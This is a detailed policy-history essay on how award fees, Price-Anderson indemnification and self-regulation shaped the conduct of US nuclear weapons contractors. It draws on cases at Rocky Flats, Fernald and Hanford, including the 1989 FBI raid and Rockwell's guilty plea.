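Award fees are small compared with the plants' budgets. Rocky Flats had a budget of $437 million in 1989, according to Voice Media Group's *Minding the Store*, and Rockwell's award the year before was a little over 2 per cent of that. Pantex is similar today, with a fee of between $33 million and $39 million a year if the cost base is close to the contract's estimated value.

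To the contractor, though, the fee is almost the whole profit. If Rockwell's share of the 1988 pool had been ten percentage points lower, it would have lost $1.25 million, about 0.3 per cent of the plant's budget but an eighth of Rockwell's award. The government also owned the plant and advanced the money to run it, so Rockwell needed little capital to earn its fee. A lower fee should matter more now that most operators are companies set up for a single site, with no other business to make up for a bad year. Their parent companies can see the rating, and so can the officials who decide whether to extend the contract.

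Recent awards have varied much more than Rockwell's did:

- Los Alamos National Security received $6.25 million of a possible $63 million for 2014, after what officials called a "First Degree" performance failure. POGO's *Nuclear Contractor's Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent* mentions unauthorised changes to the way the laboratory handled radioactive waste among its faults.
- Consolidated Nuclear Security took over Pantex and the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge in July 2014. It later scored 57 out of 100 and earned $11.4 million of just under $20 million, as ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 20 No. 21* reported. Its president wrote to employees to express the company's disappointment.
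- Savannah River Nuclear Solutions received 68 per cent of its available fee in fiscal 2013, partly because construction of a waste building had fallen behind schedule, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 4*.

A fee can only steer managers towards what officials measure, so if the performance objectives are poor, a contractor that works hard for its fee may put its effort into the wrong things. In *Energy Management* (1991), GAO found that the Albuquerque office, which then administered the contracts at four large weapons plants, used objectives that did not produce effective evaluations.

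The fee is also a weak incentive for a company that faces a much larger loss. In the autumn of 1989, according to the grand jury, Rockwell's director of environmental affairs warned its chairman that continuing to operate Rocky Flats would expose the company to criminal prosecution. Rockwell decided to give up the contract, which carried an award of nearly $10 million a year.

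## How indemnification moved losses to the government

Rockwell gave up Rocky Flats because it feared criminal prosecution. Lawsuits from nearby landowners were less of a threat, because the government had promised to pay claims like theirs. The landowners sued Rockwell and Dow, the previous operator, in 1990 over plutonium that had reached their property, and settled 26 years later for $375 million. Because of the government's promise, the size of the settlement mattered much more to the Treasury than to either company.

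### Two systems in one Act

The promise comes from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which treats commercial power reactors and government contractors quite differently.

A company that runs a large power reactor must buy private liability insurance, which provided $450 million of cover in 2021. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the rest, up to $165.9 million per reactor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the insurance and the shared payments together made about $16.3 billion available for each accident, and the industry is not liable for anything above that total. Congress set up the shared pool in 1975 so that the government could gradually stop indemnifying power plants.

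Weapons contractors pay no premiums and belong to no liability pool. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) explains that the Department neither buys insurance against nuclear liability nor requires its contractors to, and pays the claims itself. The Price-Anderson Act exempts this promise to pay from the usual rule that an agency cannot commit money before Congress has appropriated it, so contractors' protection does not depend on the size of that year's budget.

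The first drafts of the Act, written in 1956, left out the Atomic Energy Commission's own contractors because the drafters assumed the Commission's existing indemnities were good enough. Charles Weaver, a vice president of Westinghouse, told Congress that they weren't. His company's indemnities depended on the availability of funds, did not cover claims that arose after the work ended, and did not protect its suppliers. Later that month, Senator Clinton Anderson introduced a bill that included contractors.

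Even then, cover was optional. Before 1988 the Department's rules routinely allowed it only where an official had determined that a nuclear accident could cause at least $60 million of damage. According to Brown, officials found it very distasteful to declare this in public. In 1988 Congress made cover mandatory for any contract that involves a risk of nuclear liability.

### How much the government promises

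The Act limits the total damages that courts can award for one accident, so that limit is also the most the government has promised to pay.

| From | Limit for one accident in the United States | How Congress set it |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $500 million | Fixed sum |
| 1988 | About $7.3 billion | Tied to the limit for power reactors, and about $9.4 billion by 1998 |
| 2005 | $10 billion | Fixed sum, adjusted for inflation at least every five years |
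| 2009 | $11.96 billion | Inflation adjustment |
| 2013 | $12.70 billion | Inflation adjustment |
| 2018 | $13.70 billion | Inflation adjustment |
| November 2023 | $16.59 billion | Inflation adjustment |

The Department of Energy's *Adjustment of Indemnification Amount for Inflation* (2023) gives the most recent figure. The original $500 million indemnity stayed the same for 31 years, so inflation steadily reduced its value to the public.

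Congress last extended the Act in a March 2024 spending package, according to Nuclear News' *Congress votes on Price-Anderson Act extension* (2024). The Department can now sign new indemnity agreements until 31 December 2065. Congress also raised the indemnity limit for contractors' accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

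### From a release to a payment

If a weapons plant releases radioactive material, neighbours who want compensation must show that there was a "nuclear incident", which means that the hazardous properties of nuclear material caused injury, illness, death, damage to property or loss of its use. Since 1988 the Act has also covered the cost of a precautionary evacuation, even if nothing escaped. It excludes claims arising from acts of war and workers' compensation claims by people employed in the activity that caused the accident, but it covers sabotage and terrorism.

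The harm must also come from work done under a contract with the Department. Cotter Corporation bought radioactive waste for its own commercial use, and people later brought claims over how it had handled the waste. Cotter sued the government for indemnity, arguing that a contractor of the Atomic Energy Commission had originally produced the material. The Department replied that this connection was too weak, because the government had sold the waste to another private buyer before Cotter acquired it.

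Federal agencies are immune from many lawsuits, so the neighbours usually sue the contractor rather than the Department. They don't need to work out which company has the most money, because the indemnity covers anyone legally liable for the accident, including people with no contract. When Congress debated the Act in 1957, the example was an airline whose badly maintained plane crashes into a reactor. The airline would get the same protection as the reactor's operator.

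The federal district court for the area where the accident happened can hear all the claims together. It applies that state's law on civil wrongs, so whether the neighbours have to prove negligence may depend on where they live. The Act makes an exception for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", an accident that causes substantial damage off the site. The defendants then give up most of their defences, and victims need to prove only that the accident caused their harm. As of 2021, officials had never applied this label. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power reactors, considered it after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and decided against it.

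The government also pays the contractor's lawyers, as long as the Department approves the costs. Once the Department expects to have to pay a claim, the Act lets it take over the contractor's defence, and it has the final say on any settlement.

If a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, the President has 90 days to send Congress a plan for compensating everyone in full. Congress has committed to doing whatever it considers necessary to pay victims fully and promptly. In 1981 the Department described the limit as mainly a way of bringing a large accident back to Congress. It may work that way, but victims would still depend on a vote. Critics told the Department in 2021 that the estimated cost of the Fukushima accident in Japan was hundreds of billions of dollars, many times the limit. Japan, like Germany and Switzerland, sets no limit on nuclear liability.

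### Gross negligence and wilful misconduct

The Department of Energy states that the indemnity applies even if the contractor caused the accident through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. This is more generous than ordinary liability insurance, which generally excludes deliberate harm. It is also more generous than several of the Commission's early contracts, which withheld cover if a company's senior managers had acted in bad faith or caused the loss by wilful misconduct.

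A good reason to cover misconduct is that victims need the money however the contractor behaved. If the cover lapsed whenever a contractor behaved badly enough, the people harmed by the worst contractors would have to rely on those firms' own assets. A large accident could bankrupt a firm before it had paid everyone.

However, this only explains why the government should pay the victims. Congress argued for three years about whether the government should then try to get the money back from a contractor that had acted recklessly.

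### The fight over getting the money back

An insurer that has paid a claim can often recover the money from whoever caused the loss, a right known as subrogation. In June 1985 Keiki Kehoe, speaking for several environmental groups, asked Congress to give the Department this right against its negligent contractors and to require the Department to use it. The Department would compensate the public in full and then sue the contractor. Senator Howard Metzenbaum took up the idea in the Senate.

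In October 1985 James Vaughan, a senior Department official, told a Senate hearing that the Department "would not object" to recovering money in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. By February 1986 it had changed its mind, calling these terms legally imprecise and warning that contractors might leave.

The contractors similarly argued that courts could not reliably tell one degree of negligence from another, that there would be more lawsuits, and that the Act would lose one of its main advantages, a single fund covering everyone. Some senators wondered whether contractors could insure themselves against gross negligence. The nuclear insurers wrote in April 1987 that the chance of a market for such insurance developing was "very remote indeed".

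An amendment that combined fines with subrogation failed in the House Energy Committee in July 1987 on a 21 to 21 vote. Three weeks later the full House rejected it by 226 votes to 193.

In the Senate, Energy Committee chairman Bennett Johnston tried fines instead, and in April 1987 his committee voted for penalties of up to $10 million. Several contractors wrote that they were unwilling to continue on those terms, and Energy Secretary John Herrington threatened to recommend a veto. Johnston then told his colleagues that they might have acted "improvidently" and that he hadn't known what profits the contractors earned. The committee replaced its proposal with a milder one.

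The Senate adopted that version by 94 votes to 0 in March 1988. It let the Department fine contractors up to $100,000 a day for breaking its nuclear safety rules and toughened criminal penalties, though the law exempted several non-profit laboratory operators from the fines. On the same day, the Senate set aside Metzenbaum's subrogation amendment by 53 votes to 41. The final law, which President Reagan signed on 20 August 1988, left cover for gross negligence and wilful misconduct unchanged.

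The law also barred courts from awarding punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, wherever the government had to pay under an indemnity. This made sense under an indemnity, because taxpayers would have paid the damages. But the ban applied only to later accidents, so the neighbours of plants that had been polluting since the 1950s could still ask for punitive damages.

The amendment that the Senate set aside was much weaker than Metzenbaum's original proposal. Senator Dale Bumpers had changed it to limit the government's recovery to the contractor's award fee, which for Rockwell was just under $10 million in fiscal 1988. A firm that could lose only its bonus for deliberate misconduct could hardly argue that the risk would ruin it. A better objection is that the government and the contractor usually defend these cases together, and a contractor that expects the government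 to sue it afterwards has a reason to hide what it knows.

The lapse in the Act between August 1987 and August 1988 gives some evidence about whether contractors would have left. During that year the University of California signed new contracts for Los Alamos and two other laboratories without Price-Anderson cover. EG&G did the same at the Nevada Test Site, as did Associated Universities at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The California contracts used a narrower indemnity that the government can give for hazardous defence work. General Electric, however, refused a nuclear power project on those terms.

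Several contractors would accept worse cover, at least for a while, but one large firm would not. The University was in an awkward position because the alternative was to close the laboratories. Nobody appears to have tried working with no indemnity, and the lapse didn't test how contractors would react if they kept full cover but had to repay the government for misconduct.

In 2001 the House returned to the idea and passed a bill that would have let the Attorney General recover money only where a company's officers, managers or superintendents had committed intentional misconduct, and only up to the profit on the contract. It passed similar provisions in 2003 and 2005, but House and Senate negotiators dropped the provision from the final 2005 law, and contractors have kept their full cover.

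### Fernald

By 1987, thirty years after the contractor indemnity began, the government had paid about $1.5 million in claims under it. About $266,000 of that was paid after a 1961 reactor accident in Idaho. The House Science Committee noted that the total was about a thousandth of one per cent of the $124 billion spent on the contracts, and concluded that the government was saving money by insuring itself.

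The calculation included only the claims that people had brought. The neighbours of a secret plant had little chance of learning they had anything to claim for, and the figure changed quickly once they did.

In 1985 people living near the Fernald uranium plant sued its operator, National Lead Company of Ohio. In 1989 the federal court ruled that the new ban on punitive damages did not apply to claims from 1951 to 1985, the whole time the company ran the plant. The Department settled the suit that year for about $78 million, some fifty times the total the government had paid under the indemnity before 1988.

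### *Cook v. Rockwell*

The Rocky Flats case was much bigger. The landowners accused Dow and Rockwell of trespass, for letting plutonium onto their land, and of nuisance, for interfering with their use of the land. They said the contamination had lowered their property values.

*Big Suits*, a magazine article that Kirkland & Ellis reprinted, describes how the government became involved. Kirkland had defended Dow from the beginning, while Rockwell had its own lawyers, who had also negotiated the terms of its indemnity with the government. In 1996 the Department told Kirkland to defend both companies, and Rockwell's lawyers withdrew. A joint defence made it harder for the two companies to blame each other, and was presumably cheaper.

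The Department also held much of the evidence. The landowners subpoenaed its records, including those on 2,600 pounds of missing plutonium, and in 1995 the judge held the Department in contempt for not complying. Because the Department would have to pay any damages, it had a financial reason to delay handing over documents that might help the landowners. Secrecy or poor record-keeping may also explain the delay.

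After a four-month trial that began in October 2005, the jury found for the landowners. Judge John Kane entered judgment in June 2008. Claims Journal's *Former Rocky Flats Contractors Ordered to Pay $925 Million* (2008) gives the amounts.

| | Dow | Rockwell | Most the owners could collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation, with interest | $653 million | $508 million | $725 million |
| Punitive damages | $111 million | $89 million | $200 million |
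| Total | | | $925 million |

The total is well below the sum of the separate awards because the judge capped the combined compensation. The compensation included 18 years of interest. Boeing was responsible for Rockwell's share because it had bought Rockwell's defence business in 1996, and the government confirmed that it would indemnify Boeing.

The jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages to punish Dow and Rockwell for how they ran the plant. The government would have had to pay this sum too, because the plant's releases took place too early for the 1988 ban to apply. Senator Johnston had introduced a bill in 1996 to extend the ban to pending lawsuits, but it never received a hearing.

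Neither company had to pay at that point, because both appealed. In 2010 the Tenth Circuit overturned the judgment in *Cook v. Rockwell International Corporation*. It held that the trial judge had not properly instructed the jury on what counts as a nuclear incident. The jury needed to decide whether the plutonium had damaged the land or stopped the owners from using it, and the presence of plutonium particles alone was not enough.

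The landowners then stopped trying to meet that definition and asked for damages under Colorado's ordinary law of nuisance. The trial court refused, but in 2015 the appeals court sided with them. Judge Neil Gorsuch, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote that the Act does not block a state nuisance claim where a nuclear incident is "asserted but unproven". Brown calls this ruling unusual. In 2021 another federal appeals court declined to follow it, holding that the Act overrides state claims for liability arising from a nuclear incident. Where courts take that view, people whose land is contaminated but not provably damaged may get nothing, even if the indemnity is generous.

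The two sides settled in May 2016. According to Courthouse News' *$375 Million Settlement for Rocky Flats Nuke Plant*, Rockwell's share was $244 million and Dow's was $131 million, and about 15,000 owners would receive money. That is an average of $25,000 each, before any legal fees.

It wasn't clear at the time how much the government would pay. But Brown lists the settlement, along with Fernald, as one of only two substantial ones in the history of the contractor indemnity, so on his account the money came from the government. He dates it to 2017 and puts it at about $325 million, although the two companies' shares add up to $375 million. Rockwell's share was about thirteen times the $18.5 million it had agreed to pay for its environmental crimes at the same plant.

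The owners near Rocky Flats waited 26 years, although the Department describes the Act as a system that compensates injured people quickly. The Act ensured that the defendant could pay, but the owners still had to win under ordinary state law against lawyers whom the government was also paying.

### Hanford and the defence of following orders

People who lived near Hanford sued its former operators, including DuPont, after a government study in the late 1980s began to estimate how much radiation they had received. They blamed the plant's radioactive iodine for their illnesses. DuPont argued that it could not be liable because it had followed the government's orders and kept its releases within approved levels.

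American courts sometimes accept this defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a military helicopter, the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if it met the government's specifications and warned officials of any dangers it knew about. But in 2008 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, refused to let DuPont use the defence.

The Ninth Circuit rejected the defence partly because it thought the defence was too new for Congress to have taken into account when it amended Price-Anderson in 1988. Courts assume that Congress means to leave well-established legal rules in place when it passes a law, but the Supreme Court had decided *Boyle* only two months before the amendments. A 1940 case had protected contractors that simply carried out the government's instructions, but the Ninth Circuit thought that DuPont had used too much of its own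 judgement at Hanford for that case to apply.

Goetz criticises the decision in *Federal Contractor Liability*, a 2011 law journal article. She points out that other courts had applied the 1940 case to military contractors before *Boyle*, and argues that it makes little sense to hold a contractor liable for work that the government could have done itself without anyone being able to sue.

The argument about dates does look weak, but Goetz's concern for the contractor matters less when the government has agreed to pay the damages. If DuPont had won, the residents would probably have had nobody to recover from, since the government would usually have been immune too. Because the court refused the defence, the residents could still sue the contractor, and the cost could then pass to the government.

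That seems fair, because the indemnity put the loss on the party that had chosen the risk. Goetz reports that General Electric later asked the government for longer cooling times to cut the iodine releases, and that the government refused because this would have reduced plutonium production. But the officials who refused had left long before anyone sued, so the prospect of paying damages can't have influenced them much.

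### What private insurance would have cost

The Department argues that paying claims itself is cheaper than buying insurance, and the figures support this. In 1998 American Nuclear Insurers, the group that covers the country's power reactors, estimated that it might offer each contractor at most $200 million of cover, for between $500,000 and $2 million a year. For 60 main contractors, the government would have paid $30 million to $120 million a year. The Fernald and Rocky Flats settlements together came to about $453 million, or roughly $7.5 million a year when spread over 1957 to 2017. The gap is large, although the comparison leaves out legal fees and smaller claims and uses dollars from different years.

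However, a premium also gives a company a reason to run its plant well, because insurers can charge more for a dangerous plant or refuse to cover it. American Nuclear Insurers has routinely refused to cover the Department's contractors, and in 1998 and 2001 it explained that the existing sites had a history of troubled operations, lawsuits and contamination, some of it still unknown. A power company without insurance could not have run a large reactor, because the law requires it to be insured. The weapons contractors kept working under the government's cover, at no cost to themselves.

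## Secrecy and self-regulation at Rocky Flats

Unlike companies that run power reactors, the weapons contractors needed neither insurance nor a licence from an outside regulator. The agency that owned their plants also ordered the products and set the safety rules, and secrecy kept most other people from checking the results. This arrangement survived largely intact at Rocky Flats, near Denver, until the FBI searched the plant in 1989.

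### How the plants escaped regulation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the Atomic Energy Commission write health and safety standards for its own plants. One section stated that it gave no federal, state or local agency any power to regulate the Commission's activities. Lawyers disagreed about how broadly this applied, since the rest of the section was about electricity.

Congress split up the Commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over commercial reactors, but the weapons plants went to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. According to Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship's *Public Awareness and Resistance to Rocky Flats (1970-1989)*, a history by opponents of the plant, critics had complained that the old Commission regulated itself, and the Department also regulated itself.

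Secrecy made outside inspection difficult because visitors to the production areas needed security clearance. In January 1974 the Commission agreed to give cleared Colorado health officers free access, according to Buffer's *Rocky Flats Site History*. That access does not seem to have lasted. Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992), which investigated the plant after the FBI search, found that from January 1985 to June 1989 the Department refused nearly every request by the state or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to inspect the plant. The Department cited national security or said that the regulators had no jurisdiction. In 1987 it applied for a permit to burn radioactive and hazardous waste in a new incinerator, but would not let the EPA look at the incinerator.

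The EPA also had little power to punish another federal agency. Its regional hazardous waste supervisor told the jury that he would have sought court orders and fines against a private company that had broken the law so extensively and for so long, but that he could not take the Department to court. The EPA did seek $114,000 in penalties over toxic chemicals in the plant's electrical transformers. Buffer reports that Rockwell negotiated this down to $47,000 in 1988 and that the Department agreed to pay it if funds were available, so Rockwell would pay nothing.

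Regulators had even less power over radioactive pollution of rivers. An assistant US attorney told Special Grand Jury 89-2 that, because of a 1976 Supreme Court decision, no federal law prohibited the Department or its contractors from dumping radioactive material into a river or lake. The jurors had heard testimony that such material had reached drinking water, but they left the subject out of their report because nobody could face charges for it.

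### *LEAF v. Hodel*

The main federal law on hazardous waste, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, took effect in November 1980. It requires a permit to store, treat or dispose of hazardous waste, and it applies to federal sites. But it does not apply to activities or substances covered by the Atomic Energy Act if the two laws would be inconsistent. The Department interpreted this exception as covering its weapons plants completely. In 1982 it set up its own waste programme, which copied the law's requirements but gave the EPA no role. In December 1983 its general counsel wrote that the plants were exempt.

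By then two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council, had sued the Department and Energy Secretary Donald Hodel. Their case concerned the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, where waste containing mercury, chromium and cadmium was leaking into groundwater and streams. Tennessee joined the suit on their side. Early in the suit, the Justice Department took a more limited view of the exception than the general counsel had. It advised that the Department of Energy could probably show that particular requirements should not apply, for example if they would force it to reveal secret data or prevent it from doing its authorised work.

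Judge Robert Taylor ruled for the environmental groups in April 1984. In his opinion, Taylor (1984), in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. Hodel*, dealt with three arguments from the Department:

- **State regulation.** The Department said that the Atomic Energy Act barred states from regulating it, which the waste law would let them do. Taylor replied that Y-12 was already subject to state and local rules under several other environmental laws.
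- **Safety standards.** The Department said that only it could set standards for its plants. Taylor found that the Act let it set standards but did not give it the exclusive right to do so.
- **Secrecy.** The Department said that the waste law would expose weapons information. Taylor agreed that a real conflict would matter, but said that the Department had to prove one and had merely asserted it. The law also let the President exempt a plant, and the Department had apparently not asked him to.

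Taylor concluded that the waste law covered everything at the weapons plants except nuclear and radioactive materials. He also found that Y-12 was breaking the Clean Water Act, partly because it had no permit for more than 200 pipes that emptied into a creek. He ordered the Department to apply for the permits it should have had, but he imposed no fine and did not order the plant to stop. He called Y-12 a "unique and essential element" of the country's nuclear defence, and noted that the Department was already taking steps to reduce the harm.

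The ruling did not settle what to do with mixed waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous, and Rocky Flats had a great deal of it. Special Grand Jury 89-2 describes how the Department gradually gave up its position. The Department left mixed waste out of its permit application in 1985, and the state notified it that the application was deficient. The Department accepted outside authority over the less radioactive kinds in July 1986, and over the hazardous part of all mixed waste in May 1987.

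That summer, lawyers at the plant began to argue that its thousands of drums of "residues", from which someone might one day extract plutonium, were not waste because nobody had thrown them away. The Department's next application therefore gave no information about the drums, and officials refused to tell Colorado how many there were or what was in them. In 1990, almost ten years after the waste law took effect, a federal judge rejected the argument in a suit by the Sierra Club (summarised in Environmental Law Reporter, *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy*, 1990).

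The Department never asked the President to exempt Rocky Flats, although it and its contractors often said that the plant could not comply. An exemption would have been legal, but the President would have had to say publicly that a nuclear plant near a large city could not meet the rules that applied to private companies. Continuing to argue about the meaning of the law avoided that political risk and, until 1989, carried very little legal risk.

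### Fires and leaks under Dow, 1952–1975

The Commission announced the plant in March 1951 but did not say what it would make. In June 1957, after an explosion had injured two workers, the Commission's Denver office first admitted that workers at the plant routinely handled plutonium.

That September a fire broke out in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves through which workers handle plutonium. Buffer records that the fire contaminated the building and caused a loss of $818,600. Young (2026) says in *FBI raids the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant in 1989* that contaminated plumes from the fire probably blew into downtown Denver. The local public remained mostly unaware of any danger from the plant until 1970.

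Meanwhile, Dow won safety awards. The company's president visited in June 1960 to present a plaque for the President's Safety Award, and in 1961 the plant passed 14.9 million hours of work without a disabling injury. These records covered only injuries to workers, so they would not have reflected a release of plutonium that hurt nobody at the time.

Plutonium was also escaping outdoors. From July 1958 Dow stored waste oil containing plutonium in 3,570 drums in a corner of the site. According to Patricia Buffer, the drums leaked between 1964 and 1967, Dow finished removing them in June 1968, and workers covered the ground with gravel and then asphalt. But the Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats History*, which Buffer also compiled, says the plant discovered the leaks in 1959 and did not admit to them until 1970, after wind had spread contaminated soil across the Denver area. The accounts may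 be compatible if small leaks in 1959 became large ones by 1964. In either case, people at the plant knew about the leaks for at least two years before the public did, and possibly for eleven.

In October 1965 plutonium chips ignited spontaneously while maintenance workers were clearing a blocked pipe, and contamination spread through Buildings 76 and 77. A much larger fire started in the same buildings on 11 May 1969, when a lump of scrap plutonium ignited spontaneously in a small metal can that probably had no lid. Firefighters took about three hours to control the fire, which caused $26.5 million of damage. The clean-up took more than two years and involved over 600 employees. The plant added water sprinklers and more fire walls, and began working with plutonium in an inert atmosphere, in which it cannot burn, only after the 1969 fire, although the 1965 fire had already shown that plutonium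 scrap could ignite spontaneously there.

The official history says that all the plutonium released in 1969 stayed on the site. After the fire, Edward Martell, a former Army radiation specialist, and Stuart Poet tested soil outside the fence and found plutonium, which Martell made public in 1970. The Commission sent two scientists from its own laboratory in New York, who confirmed the finding and mapped about 30 square miles of contaminated land beyond the site, according to Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship. The Department's later history attributes the contamination to wind-blown soil from the leaking drums. If that is right, the fire led to the discovery of contamination that had come mainly from the drums.

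Colorado responded in January 1973 by declaring land unfit for homes or businesses if the plutonium in its soil exceeded a set limit. Less than two months later, the state raised the limit tenfold and required only special building techniques on land that exceeded it. In 1974 the Commission more than tripled the size of the site by adding land, mostly on the downwind side. This put most of the land above the new limit under federal ownership, where the state could not enforce its rules. But the federal government had approved $6 million for the purchase in September 1972, before Colorado set any limit, so avoiding the limit cannot have been the original reason for it.

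In spring 1973 the state health department found tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in water downstream of the plant. Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship reports that the department told the Commission but not the public, and that for months the Commission and Dow denied that the tritium came from Rocky Flats. Colorado's governor announced the finding in September. The Commission then discovered that its own Livermore laboratory in California had unknowingly sent the plant scrap containing tritium. The EPA estimated that 50 to 100 curies had reached the reservoir that supplied drinking water to the town of Broomfield. It considered the health effect minimal, but Martell disagreed.

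In December 1973 the Commission told Dow that it would open the contract to competition, and Dow announced the following March that it would not bid. In July 1974 Dow's employees at the plant received $2.28 million in awards for superior performance, including in safety and environmental control.

### Waste and warnings under Rockwell, 1975–1989

Rockwell took over on 1 July 1975 and within weeks was briefing the local press and offering public tours. A citizens' committee monitored the plant from 1976 until its funding ended in 1981, but it could only look and ask questions. Pam Solo, its one member from the opposition, remembered that officials treated members like VIPs and "dazzled" them with technology.

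The plant became busier in the 1980s, and its workforce grew from 3,324 at the end of 1979 to 5,243 at the end of 1989. According to Special Grand Jury 89-2, the Department had about 55 employees at the site to supervise them in November 1985, and only two worked on the environment and safety, both part-time. The Department took its information on these subjects from Rockwell without checking it. Rockwell drafted its own fee reports, as well as letters for officials to send to regulators, journalists and the public.

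Most of the detailed evidence about how Rockwell handled waste comes from the same jury. It heard only one side and asked whether something was more likely than not, a lower standard than in a criminal trial.

The jury said that Rockwell had regularly burned hazardous waste without the required permit from 1980 to 1989, in an old incinerator in Building 771. Burning reduced the volume of waste by as much as 90 per cent. In November 1985 the Department's acting plant manager and Rockwell's manager signed a permit application that said the incinerator did not burn hazardous waste. According to the jury, they knew or should have known that this was false, and engineering studies had shown that the incinerator could never meet the legal standard.

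Ash from this incinerator made up a large share of the "residues". Dow had spent $50 million in 1971 trying unsuccessfully to extract plutonium from the ash, and nobody had tried since. Rocky Flats had about 4,500 drums of residues by June 1989, and some had been there for more than 20 years. One room held over 1,100 drums. In another, drums blocked the emergency exits, and many had rusted so badly that lifting them might have spilled their contents. The jury believed that the Department classed the residues as recoverable partly to avoid paying for legal storage. That would also explain why it kept ash that nobody could process.

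The Department's supervision failed even when its staff objected. On 22 February 1989 someone left a tap running, and a tank of chromic acid overflowed into the drains. The acid killed the bacteria that treated the plant's sewage. Rockwell sprayed the contaminated water onto frozen fields, as it did with other waste water. A Department employee asked it to stop until someone had identified the liquid, but Rockwell ignored the request. Rockwell told the state and the EPA about the spill on 28 February. Buffer writes that none of the acid left the site, but the jury said Rockwell had realised a substantial amount would run off the fields into Broomfield's water supply.

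The Department also ignored warnings from inside its own organisation. In December 1985 one of Rockwell's consultants reported that the wells used to monitor groundwater could not meet legal requirements and recommended starting again. In July 1986 a staff member told an assistant secretary of energy that the plant was breaking the law on groundwater monitoring. Rockwell drilled 136 new wells in 1986 and 1987, but the state found these deficient too. In 1988 the Department ranked the environmental hazards at all its sites and put the contaminated groundwater at Rocky Flats, which was moving towards the drinking water of two towns, first. Nobody at headquarters ordered local managers to comply with the monitoring rules before the FBI arrived. This is among the jury's stronger evidence against the Department, because it relies on the Department's own records rather than on the word of a contractor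 with an interest in shifting the blame.

Secrecy does not fully explain why outside regulators failed to act. Colorado's health department knew by November 1985 that the plant was breaking environmental laws, according to the jury, but neither publicised this nor pressed for charges. The EPA learned in the summer of 1988 that Rockwell was spraying waste water over old burial trenches, where it could wash uranium and other contaminants into the groundwater. It waited 18 months before asking about the practice. The jury thought both regulators preferred to spend their time on cases where the other side resisted less.

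### The raid and the guilty plea

The FBI began investigating in May 1987. When agent Jon Lipsky first suggested a prosecution to Ken Fimberg, a federal prosecutor in Denver, both pretended it was a joke, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). Nobody had ever brought a criminal environmental case against a federal facility. The FBI built its case for a search warrant mainly from permit applications and other papers in the state health department's files.

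On 6 June 1989 Lipsky arrived at Rocky Flats for what the staff thought was a briefing on ecoterrorism. About 80 FBI and EPA agents then searched the plant. The warrant alleged that the plant had broken several environmental laws between 1980 and 1988 while Rockwell and federal officials falsely claimed it was complying.

Rockwell's chairman, Donald Beall, told employees in September that an internal investigation had found no evidence that anyone at the company had intentionally broken a federal law. Two weeks later Rockwell sued the Department of Energy, the Justice Department and the EPA. The next day it agreed with the Department of Energy to hand the plant over to another operator.

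In June 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies for illegally treating and storing hazardous waste and to five misdemeanours under the Clean Water Act (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Its $18.5 million fine was the second largest ever for illegal pollution, according to The Christian Science Monitor. By Hassler's figures, no earlier fine at any of the Department's sites had exceeded about $100,000.

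The plea established that Rockwell had committed hazardous waste and water pollution crimes. The government charged neither the Department nor any individual, so the plea did not establish that the Department had conspired with the company or that any particular manager was guilty.

### The dispute over blame

By August 1991 the grand jurors had decided to indict Rockwell, its successor EG&G, five Rockwell managers and three Department managers, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). But a federal indictment takes effect only if a government lawyer signs it, and the prosecutors didn't sign. The jurors instead put their accusations into a report dated 24 January 1992, which doesn't have the legal force of an indictment. A redacted version became public a year later.

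In the report, Special Grand Jury 89-2 called the Department and Rockwell "indistinguishable co-conspirators". The jurors listed the Department as an unindicted conspirator because they could not indict a federal agency. They did not consider whether the plant had harmed the health of workers or neighbours, so the report is not evidence either way.

According to the jury, Rockwell maintained that nobody could run the plant without breaking some environmental law. American law sometimes excuses people who break the law after an official has told them that their conduct is legal. The jury also accused Rockwell of getting the Department to endorse its illegal acts so that it could use this defence later. It concluded that Rockwell had usually decided to break the law first and then obtained the Department's approval.

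The evidence supports Rockwell's defence better on some charges than on others. Lawyers in Washington had argued since at least 1983 that the waste law did not apply to weapons plants, so Rockwell did not invent that policy. Officials in Washington and Albuquerque also took part directly in the decision to make and store the cement blocks of waste that later leaked. But the defence does not fit the chromic acid spill, when Rockwell ignored the Department's request to stop spraying. It also does not cover anything Rockwell failed to tell officials, and the jury said Rockwell often left out relevant facts.

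This may help explain why no managers faced trial, though that is only an inference. Government employees told the jury that they were immune from prosecution, that they had not personally directed the illegal work, that incompetence was not a crime, or that they had relied on bad legal advice. The jury rejected all these arguments, but a trial jury would have had to convict beyond reasonable doubt. A Rockwell manager could also have pointed to permit applications that the Department's own manager had signed. In 1994 the Justice Department defended the plea agreement as "an appropriate exercise of prosecutorial discretion" and denied that improper political or personal influence had played any part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. Replies to Criticism of Its Role in Rocky Flats A-Plant Case*.

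A House subcommittee under Howard Wolpe, a Michigan Democrat, had reached a harsher conclusion. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Environmental crimes at the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons facility* (1992) records eight days of closed hearings and three of public ones that autumn. In its report, the subcommittee accused the Justice Department of "extreme conservatism" (Los Angeles Times, 1993). It also said the settlement protected Rockwell and its workers from other federal and state prosecutions, and criticised the Department of Energy for failing to control its contractors (*Report charges feds pulled punches on criminal probe*). Wolpe had worried that prosecutors might have been lenient because the government depended on Rockwell for other defence work.

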